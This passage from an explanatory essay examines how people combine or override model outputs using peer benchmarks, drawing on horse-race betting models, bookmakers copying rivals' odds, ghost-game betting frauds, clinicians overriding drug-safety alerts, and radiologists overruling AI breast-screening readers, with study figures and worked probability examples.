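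The odds are therefore only partly independent of a model like Benter's. Rival syndicates work from much the same race records, and some learned from his paper, which Bloomberg Businessweek calls a manual for a generation of gamblers. Ordinary customers' bets may also reflect the models' estimates. The Hong Kong Jockey Club color-codes its odds boards to show large swings in betting, so that the public can see which horses the syndicates are backing.

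This probably makes the odds more accurate. Marshall Gramm, an economist at Rhodes College who bets on horses, found that horses whose odds drop sharply because of computer betting return more to their backers than horses whose odds lengthen. A bettor today should expect a larger exponent on the market and a smaller one on the model than Benter needed in 1990. But agreement between the model and the market is weaker confirmation than it was then, because their errors are more correlated.

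A large bettor's own bets also distort the public odds used as the reference. Suppose a pool holds $300,000, with $60,000 of it on horse A. If the operation bets $10,000 on A, the horse's share rises from 20% to 22.6%. If its program then rereads the odds, the public's estimate will seem to have moved toward the model's, although no one else has changed their mind. Subtracting the operation's own bets before calculating the market probability removes this error. The operation cannot subtract the bets of a rival with a nearly identical model, because the pool does not show who placed them. To account for those bets, it has to keep refitting the exponents to recent races and stop betting if the model's exponent falls to zero.

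## Bookmakers who follow other bookmakers

Benter could take the odds as given and combine them with his model. A bookmaker has to set the odds and pays for its own mistakes, so it has other reasons to watch its rivals' odds.

Today the first price on a match usually comes from a statistical model, either the bookmaker's own or one supplied through a paid feed from a data company. Traders, the employees responsible for the odds, then adjust the price in response to team news and incoming bets. They also watch rivals known for accuracy and betting exchanges, where customers bet against one another. Here the model's price is the output, a trader's change is an override, and the rivals' odds are a peer benchmark.

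### Two reasons to match a rival

In the basketball game described earlier, bookmakers offer 1.80 on the home team and 2.10 on the visitors, which gives the home team a market-implied probability of 54%. Suppose another bookmaker has a model that favors the visitors, so it offers 2.10 on the home team and 1.80 on the visitors. A customer can bet $100 on the home team with this bookmaker and $100 on the visitors with a rival. The customer then collects $210 whichever team wins, for a profit of $10.

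Customers will therefore bet heavily on the home team with the outlying bookmaker. If its model is right and the home team has a 46% chance, the bookmaker keeps about 3 cents of each dollar they stake. If the rivals are right, it loses about 13 cents. Keeping the outlying price loses money on average unless the model has at least an 81% chance of being right. Even then the bookmaker gains little per dollar, because it could also keep about 3 cents, with far less risk, by matching its rivals and attracting balanced bets on both teams.

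A trader may match rival bookmakers' odds because they are a better estimate, or only because an outlying price attracts customers who exploit it. A bookmaker that changes its odds only to avoid being exploited adds to the consensus without changing its own estimate. Anyone who counts the bookmakers offering, for example, odds of 1.80 will overestimate how many separate opinions support that price.

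Incoming bets can also move a price. A large bet from a customer who usually wins is information about the match, while many bets on a popular team may only be a risk that the bookmaker wants to reduce. According to *Optimal Bookmaking* (2019), a mathematical study, a bookmaker with too much money on one of three possible results should reduce this risk by shortening the odds on that result and lengthening them on the other two. In the study's example, the bookmaker makes a profit whichever result occurs.

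Dmochowski (2026), in *The profit-bias identity in sports betting*, found no sign of this balancing at one large North American bookmaker. The data cover 1,139 Major League Baseball games, with hourly records of the odds and the public's bets. When the home team's share of the bets rose by one percentage point, its market-implied probability moved by no more than 0.01 points over the following hours, a change indistinguishable from zero. The share of bets on favorites exceeded the favorites' market-implied probability by 24 to 30 points, yet the odds were off by only 0.48 points on average (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 3.4). This bookmaker apparently tolerated unbalanced bets and relied on accurate prices. However, the public's share combines everyone's bets, so traders may still have reacted to a few customers they considered well informed.

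### How accurate the odds are

Following the market can also improve a bookmaker's estimate if the market is more accurate than the bookmaker's model. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) compared the average of many bookmakers' odds with football results. Home wins, draws and away wins occurred about as often as the odds implied, apart from a roughly constant offset of a few percentage points, which the bookmakers' margins probably explain. The R² values were 0.995 or higher. The study based its betting strategy on the bookmakers' numbers instead of building a better model.

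A fit like that shows only that the odds are right on average across many matches. Still, models rarely improve on them by much. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared closing odds, the last odds before kick-off, with forecasts that seven AI language models made two hours before each of 104 matches. The closing odds had a Brier score of 0.498 and the best model 0.497. (The score adds the squared errors for win, draw and loss, so giving each a one-third chance would score 0.667.) No model's advantage remained statistically significant after the study's planned correction, although the closing odds could reflect up to two hours of extra news.

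*Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) compared the accuracy of published models with that of bookmakers. The best model was trained using bookmakers' odds and was only slightly more accurate than the odds alone. Several of the other models were compared with older and probably weaker odds.

A model can match the market's average accuracy and still disagree with it usefully on individual games. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* describes a model that was very close to the bookmakers in overall accuracy but gave high expected returns from bets against each of seven bookmakers in four leagues. A trader who replaced that model's output with the market's odds would lose the information behind those returns.

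It also matters which odds a trader follows. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes closing odds as harder to beat than opening odds because they reflect information that has arrived through trading. The same study gives a margin of about 2.5% for Pinnacle, a bookmaker that others often treat as a benchmark, and about 4.5% for the other bookmakers in its data. In a game priced as evenly matched, a bettor can profit at Pinnacle if a team's true chance is above 51.3%, compared with 52.3% at the larger margin. Pinnacle therefore has less room for error, which is a reason to expect its odds to be accurate, but a trader should still score any rival's past odds before following them.

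None of these comparisons isolates the traders' manual overrides, because the posted odds they use could have come from a trader, the bookmaker's software or a copied rival. Closing odds, for example, could be more accurate than opening odds because traders have good judgment or because software follows the market. A direct test would need the model's price and the trader's price for the same match at the same moment. The comparisons also don't test whether exchange prices are more accurate than bookmakers' odds.

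### Ghost games

Following rivals is most dangerous for a bookmaker when they all rely on the same faulty information. In a series of frauds known as ghost games, bookmakers took bets on football matches that were never played or were played by impostors. Marsh (2015), in *The 'ghost game' phenomenon*, uses "ghost game" only for matches with no players and calls a match between impostors a "fake match".

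Both frauds exploit the way bookmakers get data from small matches. When a match isn't televised, a data company often relies on a single scout at the ground, whom it pays around €50 to report goals and attacks as they happen. The company sends these reports to bookmakers, whose software updates the odds within moments. Bookmakers also use the reported score to decide which bets have won. The same scout therefore supplies both the data used to set the odds and the result that would normally show the odds were wrong.

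According to Marsh, criminals offer scouts €300 to €500 to delay reporting a goal. A 30-second delay gives an accomplice time to bet on a goal that has already gone in. A scout who invents the whole match knows the final score before the betting starts.

An honest scout can report false data. On 4 August 2014, bookmakers offered live odds on a friendly in Portugal between Freamunde, a Portuguese third-tier club, and Ponferradina, from Spain's second division. According to Scott's *A ghost game and the corruption threat to football*, a scout for the data company RunningBall watched a game and reported a 2–1 win for Ponferradina. Freamunde's website carried the same score. But neither club was there, and the man who had rented out the pitch called it "a fun game among friends". The scout may have reported every goal correctly and been wrong only about who was playing.

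#### Why SBOBET's enquiry failed

The match between the Belarusian clubs Slutsk and Shakhtyor Soligorsk had no players. VICE's *How Gamblers Use 'Ghost Matches' to Make a Killing* dates it to 3 February 2014, but the year was almost certainly 2015. Marsh, writing in March 2015, places it in the previous month, and SBC News' *Sportradar* reports that a white paper by the data company Sportradar gives 3 February 2015. LawInSport's *Integrity in sport update* records that the BBC covered the payout on 2 March 2015.

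In the invented match, Shakhtyor led 1–0 with minutes left before Slutsk, the underdog, scored twice. Bet365 and SBOBET both took bets. SBOBET became suspicious and sensibly held its payments while it contacted Slutsk. It then received a statement in Russian, apparently from the club. "We got a statement that the game took place, so we paid out," an executive at SBOBET's operator said in BBC's *'Ghost games' betting scam costs bookie thousands of pounds*.

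Slutsk denied any involvement. Shakhtyor said hackers had broken into its website and mailbox, and its site had carried a false match report. The email and the report looked like two confirmations of the scout's data, but both probably came from the people behind the fraud.

A confirmation is stronger evidence when it is harder for a fraudster to fake. Suppose SBOBET had thought the match equally likely to be real or invented. If clubs confirm real matches 95% of the time and fraudsters can fake a confirmation 80% of the time, a confirming email lowers the chance of fraud only from 50% to 46%. If fraudsters can fake only one phone call in 20, a confirming call lowers it to 5%. SBOBET would have to get the phone number from somewhere other than the clubs' websites, since one of those was already compromised.

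#### What two hundred bookmakers knew

In March 2020, the coronavirus pandemic stopped most professional football, leaving bookmakers short of matches. On 21 March a Facebook page advertised the Azov Cup, a friendly tournament for four lower-league Ukrainian clubs. The data company Betgenius supplied a feed, and BetFred, Bwin, 188bet and others offered odds, according to Nicholson's *Ukraine 'ghost' games fool bookies and punters*. Estimates of the amount staked run as high as £100,000.

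A customer who compared those bookmakers would have found several established companies offering the same matches. Their agreement was almost no evidence that the matches were real, because they relied on the same feed. Suppose a bookmaker that checks fixtures itself misses one false match in ten. Two bookmakers checking independently would both miss a given false match only one time in 100. But if both take their fixtures from a data company that misses one in ten, both will list the false match one time in ten, and so will every other bookmaker that uses the company's feed.

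More than 200 bookmakers offered a match in Brazil between Andraus Brasil and Grêmio Serrano on 25 March 2020, and customers reportedly staked £1.4 million on it. Nicholson, in *Brazilian 'ghost' game offered on 200 betting markets worldwide*, reports that some kind of game apparently took place. Andraus's lawyer said the club had arranged it to scout Serrano's players, but Serrano's lawyer said Serrano had sent no team and the players were not theirs. Nicholson names no data supplier, so the bookmakers may have used more than one feed. Even several feeds would only weakly confirm the match if they all relied on the same announcement.

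The stakes average less than £7,000 per bookmaker. At a 5% margin, each bookmaker could expect to earn about £350 from the match, so it had little reason to pay for its own check, especially when so many other bookmakers seemed satisfied.

Yet a trader could have checked for free whether anyone was allowed to play at Andraus's ground that day. Ukraine was under quarantine, and the authorities had suspended football in the surrounding region. This evidence didn't depend on the scout, the feed or a rival's odds.

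### How the frauds came to light

In the Ponferradina case, the warning came from the betting odds. On the morning of the match, Federbet, a company that monitors gambling markets, noticed that the odds pointed strongly to a 2–1 Ponferradina win, the same score the scout reported. According to Hill (2015), in *The ghosts fixed the match*, Federbet contacted the Spanish league, which telephoned a Ponferradina official. The official replied that the players were having breakfast at home in Spain.

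The market's forecast was excellent when judged by the recorded score. A bookmaker that moved its odds toward 2–1 would have improved its Brier score and reduced its losses but still have been taking bets on a fraud. The change in odds was useful only because someone treated it as a reason to investigate.

Monitoring the betting doesn't always work. In January 2014, a RunningBall scout sent data from a supposed match between the Armenian teams Ulisses Yerevan and Gandzasar, which were at training camps 300 kilometers apart. Marsh found nothing suspicious in the betting beforehand. Some warning signs don't depend on betting patterns. Marsh notes that organizers of ghost games often announce a distant new venue at the last minute, which discourages honest scouts from attending.

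Suspicious betting also helped expose the Azov Cup. Betgenius and its customers flagged it after three matches, according to Legal Sports Report's *Betgenius Defends Integrity Protocols After Alleged Ghost Games In Ukraine*, though Nicholson counts four. When the Ukrainian football association asked the clubs and regional associations, they all said the teams had not played.

Betgenius insisted that the games had taken place, saying its staff had verified them by sound and video. Francesco Baranca, the association's head of ethics, thought it impossible that anyone was playing under quarantine, and SBS's *Match-fixers accused of running 'ghost tournament' during COVID-19 crisis* notes that Betgenius produced no screenshot. A later EU-funded study described players wearing the real clubs' kits, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. If so, people probably did play, but the clubs were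 right to deny that it was their teams. Sound and video can show that a scout is at a football match, but not which teams are playing.

### What changed afterward

Betgenius reduced the number of matches it offered. RunningBall's parent company had promised stricter controls after the Portuguese match. Sportradar's white paper recommended checking every fixture with the sport's governing body and recording background noise to prove that a scout was at the ground. Checking fixtures is more valuable against impostors because a governing body can ask the clubs themselves.

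This check works only if the data company acts on the answer. The Ukrainian association's *Statement of UAF Ethics and Fair Play Committee regarding "ghost" matches* complained that data suppliers would not stop a feed at the association's request. One supplier replied that the association was a third party. The association also had a financial interest, since it wanted to sell exclusive data rights. Josimar's *Playing both sides of the pitch* reports that the association later signed a contract with the supplier FeedConstruct and that, by the association's account, two competing companies then gave in. An exclusive contract makes it easier to stop a false feed, but it also leaves bookmakers with fewer independent sources.

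Suspicious friendlies remain common. Sporting Intelligence's *Want to fix a football match* reports 68 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, counting all kinds of suspected fixing. The fall may be due only to the 2024 European Championship, which gave bookmakers better matches to offer that summer.

#### Cancelling bets after an obvious error

Bookmakers' terms commonly let them cancel a bet, or settle it at a corrected price, if the odds were an obvious error, such as 22.0 typed instead of 2.20. Stock exchanges have similar rules for cancelling trades. In betting, a large difference from rivals' odds is often the main evidence that a price was wrong.

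That test can catch one bookmaker's typing mistake, but it would not have caught the ghost games, because a bookmaker's odds on a match that did not exist could still match its rivals' odds. A bookmaker needs a separate rule for false events. After the Ponferradina match, the British bookmaker Gala Coral said it would pay the winning bets and refund the losing ones, according to Gambling Update (2014). This was generous to customers, but any fraudsters who had bet with Gala Coral would have kept their winnings.

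An obvious-error rule can also favor the bookmaker, which has more reason to look for mistakes in bets it has lost. Suppose 100 customers each stake $10 at the mistaken 22.0, each on a different match with a 45% chance of winning. If the bookmaker refunds the 45 winners and keeps the losers' stakes, it makes $550. If it pays the winners at the correct 2.20, it makes $10.

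## Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

When a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system, software checks the order and may interrupt with a warning. Doctors override most of these warnings. The hospital may never learn whether a particular warning was right, so researchers often ask other clinicians to judge the override.

### From the order to the override

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The ordering system checks the order and the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, against a database of rules. Many hospitals buy this database from a company and adjust it. The database has a rule for this pair because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. An alert window then interrupts the order. The doctor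 can cancel the order or override the alert, which sometimes requires choosing a reason from a list.

The model is the software with its rules, and its output is a warning that the drug is too risky for this patient. The doctor's reference may be a recent blood test, the patient's history of taking both drugs without trouble, or the usual practice on the ward. Overriding the alert replaces the software's output with the doctor's judgment, while lowering the warfarin dose and testing the patient's blood more often is closer to blending the two. The outcome is whether the patient suffers an adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine).

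Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 3.1 million alerts about interacting drugs from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 91% of them. Of the reasons they recorded, 40% were about monitoring the patient or taking precautions, and 6% were about past tolerance. These reasons are weak evidence of what the clinicians were thinking. About 85,000 overrides had a recorded reason that could not apply to a drug interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Choosing "will monitor" also doesn't show that monitoring took place, because at nearly every site the clinician had to order it separately.

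### What an override rate can show

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, reviewers read patients' charts and judged whether each override was appropriate. For each type of alert, the table gives the range of results across the studies that reported it separately.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
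|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |

Newer reviews have not narrowed the ranges much. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

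An override rate alone can't show whether the software or the clinicians were right. For example, two hospitals might each have 1,000 alerts, 50 of them about a real danger, and doctors at both might override 900. If the doctors at the first hospital heed all 50 real warnings, their overrides do no harm. If the doctors at the second dismiss alerts without reading them, they will override about 45 of the real warnings.

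At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff had spent years tailoring an older prescribing system. In intensive care, clinicians overrode 74% of that system's kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 27% of those overrides appropriate. After the hospital moved to a commercial system, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88% of those overrides appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides could have risen without any improvement in clinicians' judgment, because the new system gave them more bad warnings to dismiss. About half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had given no alerts.

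Clinicians can be mostly right even when they override every alert. EHRIntelligence describes a study at the same hospital in which clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts recommending kidney-related dose changes. Reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate.

The override rate can also change without a change in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply at the Mayo Clinic in April 2023. Investigators found no error in the alert's logic. The clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, and nurses at the hospital where most of the overrides occurred thought the alert was outside their job.

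High override rates are often taken as a sign of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings begin to dismiss important ones too. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review of 22 earlier reviews, Ray, Wilson and colleagues found that only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was a count of alerts, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. They also argue that fatigue is a likelier explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. Clinicians who override one type unusually often may be misjudging that risk.

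### Overrides and harm in six intensive care units

The Boston figures for the commercial system come from a study of six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Clinicians there overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers reviewed 2,448 of these overrides, choosing kinds of alert that were frequent or could signal serious harm. A group from several professions wrote the criteria for an appropriate override, using published guidelines and clinical experience. Two pharmacists graded each override separately, agreed on 92% of them, and discussed the rest. They judged 81.6% appropriate.

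Patients received the drug after 1,636 of these overrides. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' grades searched for injuries and found 56 adverse drug events, but considered only four definitely due to the drug. The 2020 review reports 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Both figures are unweighted averages over five types of alert, so 21 overrides of alerts for older patients count as much as about 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. The difference was still large for interaction alerts alone, with rates of 11.4 and 2.0.

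How the researchers defined injury may partly explain its association with inappropriate overrides. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, an electrocardiogram measurement that can warn of dangerous heart rhythms. The pharmacists' criteria for grading overrides included the patient's QT interval before treatment, and the researchers counted a later reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. A patient who started with a long interval was probably more likely both to have an override graded inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds regardless of the drug's effect. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure, but not for the starting interval.

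### Who grades the overrides

The pharmacists' close agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) covers the same hospital's intensive care units in 2016. Its reviewers agreed 94% of the time, yet they judged none of 15 interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 82% in the larger study. The sample was small and included only overrides that clinicians had marked "Inaccurate warning". But the reviewers also used different criteria, under which an override was inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare that harm was. By that standard, almost any override of a correctly triggered interaction alert is inappropriate, even if the doctor is watching the patient closely.

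A panel of clinicians is a peer benchmark, and its errors are likely to correlate with those of the clinicians it grades. If everyone at a hospital believes a drug combination is harmless, the panel will approve the overrides whether or not the belief is true. The same problem can arise when a panel of radiologists overrules an AI image reader.

In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers initially accepted 11.8% of alerts for very severe interactions. The study concluded that most overrides were justified, because pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Yet the reviewing pharmacists had overridden more than 90% of two common kinds of alert, so their agreement with prescribers may reflect either sound judgment or a shared habit of dismissing alerts. The study had stronger evidence against one kind of alert, which warned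 about two anticoagulants prescribed within 14 days of each other even when the patient was not taking them together.

Panels can also be biased toward the software. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* checked its criteria with an expert panel that included companies that sell rule databases. If reviewers grade overrides using the same expert opinion that produced the rules, they will tend to side with the alert. That opinion may be poorly supported, because many listed interactions lack evidence about patient outcomes (*Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital*).

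Adverse drug events are a better test because they don't depend on whether colleagues approve of the override. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) found that reviewers judged only 0.5% of overrides of high-priority alerts appropriate. But there were 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides, so most of the overrides that reviewers faulted led to no recorded injury. Those overrides may still have been wrong, since a 5% risk may be too high when a safer drug is available.

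Studies of overridden alerts need many cases. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts for contraindicated drug combinations, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Such studies can also miss injuries that develop slowly. The cholesterol drug simvastatin, for example, can damage muscle when combined with certain other drugs, but this usually happens only after the patient has left intensive care.

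A more basic gap is that these studies count injuries after overrides but not after accepted alerts. A patient whose doctor accepts a false alert may go without a useful drug. To learn whether overriding is better than accepting, researchers would have to count both kinds of harm. Few studies count either. Only five of the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

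### Facts about the patient and habits of the ward

A patient's past tolerance of a drug is much better evidence than the ward's usual practice, because it distinguishes one patient from another. Suppose 10% of patients with a recorded allergy to a drug are truly allergic, and an allergic patient reacts to a dose 90% of the time. One dose without a reaction lowers the chance of allergy from 10% to about 1%. Learning that colleagues override 99% of such alerts leaves the chance at 10% if they override equally often for allergic and non-allergic patients.

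Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. In 70% of them, the patient had received the drug before. But some of those patients had received it only before the hospital recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress 52–70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure is easier to defend. The study looked only at whether patients had received the drug, so even for that 52% the hospital should check that no reaction followed.

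Yet clinicians overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or had no record of receiving it (98.8%). They also overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions. These similar rates are consistent with alert fatigue, and Masud and colleagues consider habit a possible explanation. Physicians told them informally that they often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default.

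*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Past use is weaker evidence of safety here than for an allergy, because a patient who took a painkiller briefly without trouble may still be harmed by longer use.

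A recorded claim that a patient tolerates a drug can also be wrong. The 2020 review mentions a clinician who overrode an alert for the antibiotic vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had taken it before without a reaction. The patient received the drug and developed a patchy rash.

A colleague's advice is a better reason to override an alert than general custom if the colleague has examined the patient. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, six of the 18 override explanations that clinicians gave in their own words cited another provider's recommendation. But deferring to someone is risky if that person doesn't know they are being relied on. In Wright and colleagues' data, clinicians attributed about 53,000 overrides to someone else's responsibility, giving reasons such as "defer to pharmacist". The prescribing system may not notify the pharmacist, so the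 clinician and the pharmacist may each assume the other has checked.

### Using patient data in the alert

One way to try to improve alerts is to show clinicians the relevant test results. A six-month randomized trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians added the patient's latest potassium and creatinine levels to alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium dangerously. For high-risk patients, physicians heeded 15.3% of the alerts with test results and 16.8% of ordinary alerts, a difference that was not significant. For normal-risk patients, they heeded 14.6% and 18.6%, respectively. Seeing the test results seems to have reassured physicians about normal-risk patients without making them more careful with high-risk ones.

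Software can instead use the data to decide whether to interrupt. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, wrote rules that do this for eight high-priority interactions. Tests on past hospital records suggested that the rules could cut interruptions by more than half. This is an improvement only if the suppressed alerts were unnecessary, which requires a separate check.

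A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested a simpler filter that kept only the alerts experts considered high-risk in that setting. The units adopted it in random order. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, clinicians gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024). Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all.

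### Making alerts harder to dismiss

Clinicians follow an alert much more often when they can't easily bypass it. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alert level. It also doesn't show how many of the stopped prescriptions were dangerous.

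The University of Pennsylvania ran a randomized trial of a nearly unavoidable alert for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A response counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports a success rate of 57.2% with the stronger alert and 13.5% with the usual procedure. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it. None of the four came to harm, but checking for problems only after overrides would have missed all four delays.

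## Radiologists who overrule an AI reader in breast screening

Reviewers who grade overridden drug alerts often have little beyond their own opinion to judge by. Researchers have a better chance of finding out who was right in breast screening, because they can follow the women whom a panel decides not to recall and count the cancers that appear later.

In many European screening programs, two radiologists each read every mammogram, which is called double reading. If one or both flag it as suspicious, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and possibly a biopsy. British programs call this step arbitration, and the rules for it vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers two London centers. One sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sends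 every proposed recall.

An AI system can replace one of the radiologists or join them as a third reader. Its output is a recommendation to recall the woman, usually with a box around the suspicious area. The panel can then overrule the model, using its own judgement as a peer benchmark. Like the panels that grade drug-alert overrides, it is likely to share its colleagues' errors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German unit where the panel consists of two readers and a program director, so a radiologist who saw nothing wrong may help decide whether the AI was right.

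### How a Stockholm panel treated the AI's flags

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which enrolled women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. The trial used a paired design. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and software from Lunit read it separately. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, the case went to a consensus meeting. The researchers could then compare what two radiologists found with what one radiologist and the AI would have found.

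The radiologist and the AI together detected 4% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* But the researchers were concerned that radiologists too often agreed with the AI when it was wrong and disagreed when it was right. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, sorted the 5,489 flagged mammograms by who had flagged them. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of flags.

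| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet the 263 recalls that began with one radiologist's flag found nine cancers, while the 86 that began with the AI's flag found 19.

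The meeting also gave too much weight to a second radiologist's agreement. The number of cancers found per 1,000 flags rose from 5 to 14 when a second radiologist agreed with the first, and from 5 to 97 when the AI did. Yet the meeting recalled 57% of the women flagged by two radiologists and only 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist. Nearly half of all recalls were of women the AI had not flagged, and those 623 recalls found 18 of the trial's 235 cancers.

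The table can't show whether the meeting dismissed too many of the AI's flags, because it counts only cancers found after a recall. A yield of 22% is what one would expect if the panel picked out the few AI flags that looked most like cancer, and the other 1,800 could have been almost all false alarms. But if one in 100 of them was a cancer that further tests would have found, the meeting missed 18, about as many as it caught.

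### Stricter and more lenient panels

Two other programs have tried a similar arrangement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in Aberdeen whose mammograms had ordinary double reading while an AI called Mia ran in the background. When the AI flagged a woman whom the human readers had decided not to recall, reviewers looked at her images again. Lehnen and colleagues' German unit sent the AI's flags to the regular consensus meeting. Its figures for AI-only flags come from subtracting the double-reading results from the results for all three readers.

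| Program | AI-only flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% | 8 |
| German unit | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 6.7% | 12 |

The German panel was about four times as likely as the other panels to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged, but it found only slightly more cancers per flag. This suggests that the stricter panels were picking the right women, but the evidence is not strong because there were few cancers and the three programs used different software, which flagged different shares of women.

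In Aberdeen, reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They may have been dismissing the AI out of habit, as happens with drug alerts, or many of its marks may have been obviously harmless. But four of the 11 cancers were in women whom the human panel had decided not to recall at ordinary arbitration, and who were called back only after the AI's flag prompted another look.

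A panel's willingness to follow an AI also depends on how often the AI raises an alarm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system with a "safety net", which warns radiologists when they are about to pass a mammogram that the AI has rated highly suspicious. The safety net triggered in only 1.5% of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalled women had cancer. Consensus meetings also considered 8,032 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. They overruled the AI and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer.

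### Following dismissed flags to later cancers

If a study uses the panel's decision to define a false alarm, it can't show that the AI was right when the panel disagreed. Lehnen and colleagues, for example, counted a case as negative when the panel recommended no further tests. If the AI had spotted a cancer and the panel had dismissed it, the study would therefore have counted the dismissal as correct.

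Whether a woman later develops cancer doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. Warren and colleagues used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, so they already knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. They compared the original two readers with the first reader paired with an AI made by Google, which also employed some of the researchers. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each center's usual rules. These readers could see the AI's boxes but not its confidence level.

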